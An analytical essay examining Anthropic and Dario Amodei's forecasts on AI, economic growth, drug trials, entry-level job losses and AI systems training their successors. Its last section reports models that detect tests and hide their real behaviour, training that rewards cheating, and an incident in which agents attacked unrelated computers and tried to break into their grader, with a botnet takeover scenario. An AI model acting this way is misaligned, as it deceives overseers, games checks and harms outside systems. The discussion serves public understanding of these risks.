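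The argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because it applies even if powerful AI exists. If AI does a share $p$ of all work instantly and for nothing, people move to the rest, and the economy needs the different kinds of work in fixed proportions, then by Amdahl's law output can grow to at most $1/(1-p)$ times its old level. With half of all work automated, output doubles once and then stops growing. A decade of 10 percent annual growth would need AI to take over at least 61 percent of today's work, and a decade of 20 percent growth at least 84 percent. Nursing, building and cooking would be hard to fit into the remaining 39 or 16 percent unless robots improve quickly. Fixed proportions are a strict assumption, since people can buy more of whatever becomes cheap, but the remaining work would still hold back growth.

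Amodei takes this worry seriously and credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising it. He answers that he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress. They no doubt would, but that doesn't show whether the whole economy would grow by 4 percent or by 20.

By June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI was likely to bring fast growth, and he worried about how the gains would be distributed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", in which many people lose their work and the gains go to others.

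### Trials and regulators

However quickly AI finds new drugs, companies still have to test them on people. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes 7–8 years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. At that speed, no candidate that entered the process after powerful AI arrived would reach patients within five years, and only those that entered in the first two or three years would do so within a decade, so the compressed century depends on much faster trials.

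His 2024 answer was that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics bear him out. For a simple comparison of two groups, a standard rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each as

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the size of the drug's effect divided by the natural variation between patients. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, and a strong one with an effect of 0.8 needs about 25. Regulators also have faster procedures for drugs that work very well. Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which by his count took nine months to approve and should arguably have taken about two. He thinks a delay of around a year per drug is compatible with his forecast, provided that companies test many drugs at once and each needs only a few attempts.

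A more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial, but the disease doesn't develop faster. Researchers could finish the COVID trials quickly because the virus was spreading so widely that enough volunteers soon caught it. To learn whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's, they have to wait years to see who falls ill.

In the June 2026 essay, Amodei expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, with larger effects and better safety, and says the present regulatory system could not keep up. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of some slow experiments. AI models might predict how a drug moves through the body, which doses to try and whether it is toxic, which would make some animal tests unnecessary. Companies could also use synthetic control arms, which replace some of a trial's untreated patients with existing data. For ageing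 and diseases of the brain, he recommends surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements used in place of the outcome patients care about.

Most of this is cautious, since agencies would adopt a method only once it worked. Surrogate endpoints are the riskiest part. In 2021 the American regulator approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared a protein from the brain, although it was unclear whether patients' memory benefited. The manufacturer abandoned it in 2024. Amodei wants no "snake-oil drugs" but also asks agencies to drop their excessive scepticism, and that scepticism exists because so many promising drugs fail. It would be reasonable to relax it after AI-designed drugs have built up a better record. (Anthropic also sells Claude to drug companies, so it would gain from a faster system.)

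### Results so far

The results from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the early and clerical stages of drug research. The drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time it takes to write clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, according to the announcement covered in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025). But Buntz gives 10–15 years as the typical time to develop a drug, and ten weeks is less than 2 percent of that.

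Claude has also designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target molecule, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20 percent of the designs worked across 15 targets, with little human help after the first prompt. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* gives the rates as 26.7 percent for one model and 22.6 percent for another, with working binders for 14 of the targets. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10–15 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which makes the result fairly solid. But that testing still takes weeks, and a binder is only a first step towards a drug. Most of the targets were also well-studied, common benchmarks in protein design.

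Anthropic has also started to look for drugs itself. R&D World reports that the company didn't say what it would do with promising candidates, which a drug company would begin testing in clinical trials.

The most publicised result relates directly to the claim about rare breakthroughs. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which Anthropic published on 23 September 2026, reported the first findings of a biology group the company had formed that spring. Anthropic wanted to see whether general AI models could speed up discoveries like CRISPR, an aim it linked to the biology chapter of Amodei's 2024 essay.

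The group asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They picked out about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the best 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme found in viruses that infect bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs, as CRISPR repeats do. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

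Nobody yet knows what ART does. Biologists had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic says Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a neighbouring protein as parts of a larger system, The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports. The findings haven't been peer reviewed. Amodei called them "preliminary" at the UN Security Council that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, but he also predicted profound progress soon against ancient diseases. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, found the repeats "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. Amodei himself compared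 ART's current stage to the time when biologists had noticed CRISPR's odd repeats but nobody had found a use for them.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. His account appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. He came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a patent filed in 2023 that covers them. His group hadn't published its work, but he had used Claude for years and had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system. He had also shared an analysis of the 2022 experiment from which Claude later drew supporting evidence. He fears that Anthropic used this material to train its models.

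Anthropic denies it, saying that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication. New York Times reporters reviewed Mestre's messages and files, which seem to confirm that he used Claude extensively in this research but don't show that his data reached the agents that found ART. The Irish Times quotes Mestre as saying that "coincidences happen". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco who knew Mestre's work, said that many in the field were already aware of these systems.

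If Anthropic is right, Claude found in less than a day something that specialists had needed much longer to recognise, which supports Amodei's argument that more intelligence speeds up the search for new biology. The result is little evidence for that argument if Mestre's material guided the agents. Outsiders can't tell yet whether it did, because Anthropic's report didn't include the precise prompts. Mestre says somebody would need to look more closely at what the agents did.

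## The warning about entry-level office jobs

Amodei expects the economic gains from AI to come with heavy job losses. On 28 May 2025 Axios published an interview in which he warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent in the next one to five years. The article lists technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk.

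Axios reported the numbers in its own words. The closest direct quotation from Amodei describes a future in which medicine has cured cancer, the economy grows at 10 percent a year, the budget balances, and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios introduced this as one very possible scenario. Headline writers still associate the phrase "white-collar bloodbath" with Amodei, but in the article it appears only in the journalists' own text.

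He thinks AI threatens beginners first because of the work they do. In a CNN interview that month, he gave the examples of summarising a document, turning a set of sources into a report and writing computer code, and said AI was "as good as a smart college student", KRDO reported. In the sequence Axios describes, employers stop creating posts, then stop filling vacancies, and only then replace existing staff. Axios also cites Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive, who wrote that AI was breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder. Law firms, for example, have long trained new lawyers by having them review documents. If software does the reviewing, the firms will need another way to produce experienced lawyers.

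### How the wording changed

Amodei repeated the claim at an Axios conference in September, according to Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025). In November he made it on the television programme 60 Minutes, which CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* summarises. At Davos in January 2026 he repeated it in a public conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which the World Economic Forum transcribed, and in a Wall Street Journal interview, covered in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. He worded it differently again in his essays of January and June 2026.

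| Occasion | Entry-level office jobs | Unemployment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, interview | AI "could wipe out half" (Axios' paraphrase) | 10–20% | May 2030 |
| November 2025, 60 Minutes | AI "could wipe out half" (CBS News' paraphrase) | A "spike" | November 2030 |
| January 2026, Davos | Half "could be gone" (the moderator's summary, which he accepted) | 10% possible, alongside growth of 5–10% | Mid-2030, by his own count |
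| January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "could displace half", and later "will disrupt 50%" | No figure | January 2031, counted from publication |
| June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "significant enduring job loss" is a "decent possibility" | No figure | None |

The January essay repeated "1–5 years", which moves the deadline from May 2030 to January 2031 if the period is counted from the essay instead of the first interview. Amodei may not have meant to give himself the extra eight months. At Davos, a few days before he published the essay, he said, "One to five years as of six months ago, I would stick with that," which counts from mid-2025. But the essay gives no starting date, so in late 2030 he and his critics could disagree in good faith about whether the period had ended. The early end of the original range passed in May 2026 without anything like the predicted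 losses, but that doesn't refute a forecast that allows five years.

The verb in the forecast matters more than the date. Eliminating a job means the employer no longer has anyone doing it, but a job can be disrupted if the work changes a great deal, even if the same person keeps it at higher pay. Half of all entry-level office jobs could therefore be disrupted by 2030 with no rise in unemployment. Amodei uses "displace" and "disrupt" interchangeably in the same essay, and Fortune (2026) reported the prediction as jobs "eliminated". Anyone who scores the forecast later will have to choose one of these versions. The May 2025 version is the easiest to check because it includes an unemployment figure.

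He also said on 60 Minutes that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine no significant effect on jobs. He told the Davos audience that there had been no effect on the labour market when he first gave the warning, but that he was perhaps beginning to see one in software. He could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior staff, and later fewer intermediate staff.

### How many people that would be

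Official US statistics have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs, so the number of jobs the warning covers depends on a definition that Amodei leaves open. Rounded figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that compiles employment data, set some limits. The labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, is about 170 million people. About 100 million of them work in managerial, professional, sales and office occupations. This is a generous count of white-collar workers because it includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants.

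Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that the unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026. That is about 7 million people. A rate of 10 percent would be 17 million, so about 10 million more people would have to lose their jobs, or fail to find a first one, without finding other work. Over five years, that is 2 million a year.

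The next table starts from the 4.2 percent rate and assumes that half of the entry-level office jobs disappear.

| Entry-level share of office jobs | Jobs lost | Unemployment if nobody finds other work | Unemployment if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 million | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 10 million | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| 30% | 15 million | 13.0% | 8.6% |

The lower figure in the warning, 10 percent, is arithmetically possible if about a fifth of office jobs are entry-level and almost none of the people affected find other work. The upper figure, 20 percent, is much harder to reach. It would mean 34 million people out of work, 27 million more than in June 2026. Losing half of all entry-level office jobs would add that many only if there were 54 million of them, more than half of all office jobs. AI would therefore have to take many senior or manual jobs too, or the losses would have to cause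 a deep recession. The official rate could also understate the damage, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and graduates who stay at university because nobody is hiring.

### Why he thinks AI is different

Amodei accepts that earlier machines didn't cause lasting unemployment. His January essay uses farming as an example. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over some tasks entirely, and farmers did more of the remaining work. Eventually tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and now a low single-digit percentage do. Workers moved to factories and later to offices.

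He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI taking the same course, partly because it is advancing so quickly. Within two years, he writes, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers. People can't retrain at that pace, and employers and labour markets also react slowly. But he adds that speed alone makes the transition more painful without stopping employment from recovering afterwards.

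The case for lasting damage depends mostly on how many kinds of work AI can do. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require different knowledge but similar general abilities. If a machine took over only one of these fields, graduates could move to the other two. AI could affect all three at once, and it would probably also be good at whatever new jobs the economy created in response. Amodei therefore calls it a "general labor substitute for humans". This is his strongest argument, because it explains why displaced workers might not be able to move to other jobs as they usually do. But it requires AI to be nearly as general as the powerful AI he forecasts, so it depends on that forecast being right.

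Amodei also believes that AI is advancing from the lowest levels of ability to the highest. Anthropic's models went from mediocre coders to very strong ones, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. Retraining helps someone whose particular skill has become obsolete, but it does much less for someone whom machines outperform at most kinds of thinking. He fears that such people could become an "underclass" with very low wages or no work.

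This argument doesn't fit the warning about entry-level jobs well. Entry-level workers lack experience, which is different from lacking ability, and a first-year associate at a leading law firm is probably cleverer than most people. If AI displaces the less able, it should threaten 50-year-old clerks as much as 22-year-old graduates. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that models don't have the same profile of strengths and weaknesses as people, so a single scale of ability is a rough picture at best.

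His last reason is that AI developers look for and close the gaps that machines usually leave for people to fill. If a machine makes widgets but somebody has to load the raw material, and loading takes 1 percent of the old effort, the same workers can make 100 times as many widgets and keep their jobs. AI developers measure where a model fails, collect tasks of that kind and train the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this flaw was permanent. He says developers fix nearly every such weakness, often within months.

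Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, describes the same technology differently, calling AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged", according to Lichtenberg. He finds no job in the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations in which Claude handles every task. Complex work still depends on people who direct the system and catch its mistakes, and users who know their field get better results. McCrory was describing how people use Claude now, and Amodei was forecasting, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But a job can last a long time even if only a tenth of its work remains unautomated. How quickly developers fixed the hands in AI-generated images is weak evidence of how soon AI will match the judgement of a lawyer who knows what a client is afraid to mention.

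### Economists' objections and his answers

Some critics accused Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so every job a machine takes is permanently lost. Historically, new tasks have kept appearing. Amodei agrees that the amount of work isn't fixed, and says he worries about who will do the new work. His reply answers the charge of fallacy but leaves open whether AI will be able to take over new kinds of work as fast as people invent them. Nobody has evidence on that yet.

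At Davos, Hassabis agreed with the economists about the near term. He expected AI to follow the normal pattern of a new technology for probably the next five years, with some jobs suffering but more valuable ones appearing, although he thought 2026 might bring the first effects on junior jobs and internships. He said the period after AGI arrives would be "uncharted territory". Amodei answered that their views might differ only in their timelines, and that this difference depended on how fast AI takes over coding. This was a large concession, because it makes his job forecast at least as uncertain as his forecast for powerful AI.

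Another objection is that companies adopt new technology slowly, even when it works. Amodei says he has allowed for this. He expects AI that can do most or all jobs in much less than five years, but his forecast for entry-level jobs covers only half of them and allows more time, because some firms will take years to adopt the technology. He also thinks start-ups will either help slow companies adopt AI or take their customers. That could happen in software or consulting, but start-ups will find it harder to displace hospitals, courts or banks, which need licences and public trust.

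People might also move to physical work or to jobs where customers want a human being. Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up robotics, so manual work may protect them only for a while. He is less sure about jobs that rely on human contact, but notes that AI is already common in customer service and that many people find AI easier to talk to than a therapist. His sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, preferred Claude's bedside manner to that of her care providers. That's an anecdote, and these people could still turn to human professionals. His better argument is that there probably wouldn't be enough such jobs to employ nearly everyone.

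The most theoretical objection comes from the law of comparative advantage, a standard result about trade, which holds that two parties gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 1,000 reports or advise 100 clients, and a person can write one report or advise one client. The AI gives up ten reports for each client it advises, while the person gives up only one. So the person should advise clients and leave the reports to the AI.

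The law of comparative advantage guarantees people useful work but not a living wage. Suppose the AI system costs $10 an hour to run and can produce advice that takes a person an hour for 10 cents. Nobody will then pay a person more than 10 cents for that hour. Amodei makes this argument in general terms, writing that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with a human could cancel the benefit of doing so, and wages may be very low.

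The result depends on how scarce computing power is. If competition for chips raises the price of the same system to $2,000 an hour, using it to advise a client costs $20, and a person can earn up to $20 an hour. A lasting shortage would protect human wages, so Amodei's view that chips are the main bottleneck gives the economists some support, at least while demand for computing power exceeds supply.

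### A change of emphasis in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described him as sounding more hopeful than he had for most of the previous year. Amodei repeated a point from his 2024 essay, that when AI does 90 percent of a job people will do the other 10 percent, and now estimated that their productivity would rise about tenfold. He credited the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok with making similar arguments recently.

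The idea is a version of the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a British economist of the 19th century, noticed that as steam engines used coal more efficiently, Britain burned more of it. In the same way, if AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy. Whether they do depends on how strongly customers respond to the price. If wages are the only cost and firms pass on all the savings, employment changes by the factor

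$$\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}}} = (1-p)^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the share of the work that AI does and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. With $p$ at 90 percent and an elasticity of 1, employment stays the same. At 1.5 it more than triples, and at 0.5 it falls by about two-thirds. People may want far more legal advice than they can afford today. Companies are unlikely to want ten times as many annual accounts, however cheap they become. So the paradox can be true for one profession and false for the next, and it can't by itself settle what happens to office work as a whole.

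Amodei qualified the argument almost immediately, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain may produce "this big disruption". Lichtenberg points out that the Jevons effect needs time, because customers have to discover the new prices and workers have to retrain. To explain the new tone, he suggests that Amodei may have changed his mind, or that the bloodbath story may have become too damaging for a company with a Pentagon lawsuit and difficult relations with regulators.

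The change was smaller than it looked. The same 90 and 10 percent appear in the January essay, where Amodei treats this split as a stage that ends when machines do almost everything. In New York he talked mostly about this comfortable stage and said little about what follows. By June he was again warning of permanent job losses, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI copies human thinking so broadly. He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he gave warnings to help governments and companies prepare. He also expects AI to create opportunities, including billion-dollar companies run by one person.

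### His remedies

Amodei has proposed more with each statement, starting with better data on AI use. Governments collect little detailed, frequent data on which firms use AI and for what. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude, but he wants official statistics too, because governments have kinds of data that companies don't. He also wants companies to use AI to do more with the same staff rather than the same work with fewer people, and says Anthropic encourages its customers to do so. He admits in the January essay that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers who want to cut costs.

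In June he proposed ways for governments to slow the losses. Under wage insurance, as he described it, the government would pay people who have to take a lower-paid job the difference, so someone who went from $70,000 a year to $50,000 would receive $20,000. Employers who avoid layoffs would get tax incentives, and governments would fund training and help match workers with vacancies. Dimon also supported wage support and retraining. He mentioned the American aid for workers who lost jobs after the NAFTA trade agreement, but conceded that it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get.

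These measures mostly help people who already have jobs. Retention incentives do nothing for a graduate whom no firm hires, and wage insurance depends on the difference between an old salary and a new one. If employers cut entry-level work by leaving vacancies unfilled, as Axios described, the people in Amodei's original warning would benefit least from his wage insurance and tax breaks. Training and job matching might help them if there are jobs for them to fill.

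For permanent losses he proposes long-term income support. This could be a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, or universal capital accounts, which would give each person a stake in investments. Taxes on the relevant companies or higher taxes on capital gains could pay for it. In January he had called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, and told billionaires that if they didn't support a good version they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". (Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their own wealth.)

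Amodei's earliest tax idea, floated to Axios in 2025, was a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. Axios wrote that this could raise trillions of dollars. In the January essay, Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the firms that build on them earning about $3 trillion a year in total. Three percent of that is $90 billion a year, so raising $1 trillion would take about eleven years. The tax would provide about $9,000 a year for each of the 10 million extra unemployed people in the example above, which is useful but well short of a salary.

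A basic income would cost far more. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would take $3.2 trillion a year, slightly more than all the revenue Amodei imagines. He argues that fast growth should create the tax base, but his job forecast covers the next few years. If the losses come before the growth does, governments will have to find the money in an economy of roughly today's size.

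## The warning about AI systems that train their successors

The forecasts for medicine, growth and jobs all depend on when powerful AI arrives. Anthropic's leaders increasingly expect AI to bring that date forward by doing AI research. They see this as the most dangerous stage of AI development, but the industry is pursuing it deliberately. In *Import AI 455*, an essay of 4 May, Clark (2026) noted that OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and that one start-up had just raised $500 million to automate AI research.

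### From writing code to designing models

To build a new model, people write software, use it to run experiments, decide from the results what to try next, and finally spend a great deal of computing power on a training run. AI can take over this work one step at a time:

1. AI writes the code. A person describes a goal or a fault, and the model writes and tests the software.
2. AI runs the experiments. A person fixes the question and the measure of success, and the model runs the test, adjusts something and runs it again.
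3. AI chooses the experiments. The model decides which questions deserve computing time, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.
4. AI designs and trains the next model. The successor starts again at the first step, with more ability than its predecessor had.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how far this has gone in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. They say Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges, and can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The third step has barely begun. In April a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses and shared their findings, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

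Until the third step, a person decides what each piece of work is for, even if a model does all of it. From then on, people might still watch the work and stop it, but they would no longer direct it.

People who still do part of AI research slow it down, but they can also catch problems. Suppose choosing and judging experiments is 5 percent of the effort, and people keep that part. By Amdahl's law, automating everything else makes research at most 20 times faster. If AI takes over the last 5 percent too, that limit disappears and the pace depends on computing power. Full automation also removes the chance that a researcher reading one result before ordering the next experiment will notice something wrong.

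Oversight becomes harder even earlier. Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks changes before they merge. It catches bugs, but if it shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, it will miss some of the same mistakes.

### Dates and odds

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI might be only 1–2 years from building its successors on its own, which would be between January 2027 and January 2028.

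In his May essay, Clark estimated a chance of about 60 percent that by the end of 2028 a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement. He gave 30 percent for 2027 and doesn't expect it in 2026. These figures imply a chance of 30/70, or about 43 percent, for 2028 if 2027 passes without it. He thinks somebody will probably show the idea working on a smaller model first, since frontier models cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people.

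Clark also specified what would count against his forecast, which is rare among forecasts from Anthropic. If 2028 ends without such a system, he will take it as a sign of "some fundamental deficiency" in the current approach to AI that would require new inventions to overcome.

Clark's test is slightly vague, however, because he is forecasting an ability, and at one point he requires only that a system could "plausibly" build its successor. A company might have such a model and never let it try. Axios reported his forecast as the chance of a model "fully training its successor", which is an event and much easier to check.

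In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. They gave no date or odds. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was already "starting to happen" across the industry and had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer.

The term "RSI" covers a very wide range, so Amodei's September remark didn't mean that Clark's forecast had come true two years early. Amodei explained the range in a follow-up essay on 30 November, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At the mundane end, companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient or to write code that filters data. At the other end, models would build their successors, which would build theirs, without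 human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says AI isn't capable of it yet but may be soon. His September remark described the middle of the range, while Clark's odds are for something close to full RSI.

### What could keep the loop from closing

Favaro and Clark describe three futures. In the first, progress stalls and the world spends years absorbing the AI it already has. In the second, AI does most of the development work but people still set the direction, and 100 employees can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI builds its own successors. They consider the first unlikely, believe the evidence points towards the second, and call the third plausible.

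Anthropic raises the main objections to the third future itself, so the replies come from a company with a stake in the answer. One objection is that computing power limits research. A model can generate ideas for a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but running each one still takes chips and electricity. Anthropic concedes that the limit could turn out to be chip factories, power grids or the connections between chips. If a full training run takes three months, for example, a company can train at most four generations a year on one cluster, however fast its AI researchers work.

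The need for computing power limits the speed of the loop without preventing it. Anthropic says the pace would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. Developers can also improve an existing model by training it further instead of training a new one from nothing. This need is therefore a good reason to doubt a leap within a few weeks, but a much weaker reason to doubt several years of very fast progress.

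Another objection is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger. Suppose each generation of AI makes research $g$ times faster, while each new improvement takes $h$ times as much research as the one before. If the first generation takes a time $T_0$, the $n$th generation after it takes

$$T_n = T_0 \left(\frac{h}{g}\right)^n$$

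In one example, the first generation of AI takes six months to develop. If each generation doubles the speed of research while the problems get 1.5 times harder, the next two take 4.5 months and about 3.4 months, and the times keep shrinking until they reach a physical limit. If each generation instead makes research 1.5 times faster while the problems get twice as hard, the next two take 8 months and about 10.7 months. Full automation of research is therefore not enough for an explosion, because progress can slow down even when AI does all the work.

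Favaro and Clark report figures for how much faster the company's staff work with AI, but none for how much harder the problems are becoming. They reply that every ability they can measure has followed the same rising curve, and they haven't seen it bend. That is a reason to expect more progress in the next year or so, but it is weak evidence about whether progress will slow later, because a curve that will eventually flatten looks exponential until it is close to flattening.

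The last objection is that AI lacks taste, the ability to judge what is worth trying, and that this may be the part of research that matters. Clark admits that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas. Nothing more impressive has replaced Move 37, a startlingly original move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, in the ten years since, and he counts that as weak evidence against his own forecast. But he thinks AI research rarely needs such ideas. Breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, he says, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is good at that. He and Favaro add that taste may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

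The history of the field partly supports the first reply. But Clark's reason for not expecting automated research in 2027 is that it needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, so even he doesn't think persistence will be enough.

As a fallback, Anthropic also claims that AI progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because each researcher could direct far more work. That claim is too strong, because progress would keep accelerating only if humans did a smaller and smaller share of the work, which would require Claude to have that judgement.

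### Why they think it is dangerous

The first danger is that a model passes its flaws on to its successors. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend, and no current method is perfect. Clark treats each generation as a copy with a small chance of error. If each generation preserves the intended behaviour with probability $a$, the chance that the behaviour survives $n$ generations is $a^n$. At 99.9 percent per generation, the chance is about 95 percent after 50 generations and about 61 percent after 500.

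The 99.9 percent figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99 percent, the chance falls to about 60 percent after only 50 generations. At the original 99.9 percent, if developers find and repair nine out of ten flaws, the chance is still about 95 percent after 500 generations. At four generations a year, 500 generations would take 125 years, so Clark's arithmetic is frightening only if the loop runs much faster than today's training runs allow.

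The calculation also assumes that one generation's errors don't affect the next one's. Anthropic worries that they would, and that the rare misbehaviour in present models could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors. It also allows that well-aligned models might find safety methods that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop. It says it is less certain about this than about anything else in that future.

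Flaws are also hard to find. Clark notes that AI systems can often detect tests, and could give reassuring answers that hide how they would really behave. Training can also teach a model to cheat, if cheating is the easiest way to pass an exercise and the model is rewarded for passing.

A fast loop makes all this worse because it leaves too little time for testing. Evaluators need weeks or months to study a new model, and under full self-improvement the model could be training its replacement before they finish. Methods that work on today's models may also fail once models are much smarter than the people checking them. Amodei warns in his September essay that the process could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

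The third danger is that AI could concentrate power, because an early lead grows if AI speeds up AI research. If research sped up fourfold, a company three months ahead of its rival would be ahead by a year of progress at today's pace. Anthropic describes what a very small organisation might do with the labour of 100,000 people, such as watching an entire population or tailoring propaganda to each person in it. Clark sees a similar danger in the economy, where companies could own many computers and employ few people, and he doubts that markets would share out scarce AI well.

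The fears of flaws and hurried tests are reasons to go slowly, but the fear that a rival will get there first is a reason to hurry.

### The case for slowing down

In response, Anthropic's Favaro and Clark wrote in June that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily ..." work on the most advanced AI, so that safety research and society could catch up. Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), reported this as a call for an industry-wide pause. Scientific American was more accurate in writing that AI companies should be ready to slow down.

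A coordinated pause isn't an option yet. Well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Someone would have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic compares this with arms control and thinks a pause would be harder, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and anyone who cheats could take the lead. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is in front. It expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

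By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, partly because of the acceleration he saw and partly because of a summer incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that an equally misaligned but more capable group could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is evidence about how agents behave in large numbers, and isn't direct evidence about whether AI can train its successors. Amodei connects the two because faster progress would leave less time to correct such behaviour before it became catastrophic.

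His essay also explains why he thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense. When people called for one in 2023, he asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for more careful operations, more testing, and research into what happens inside models.

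His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic has committed to allow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the data centre could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

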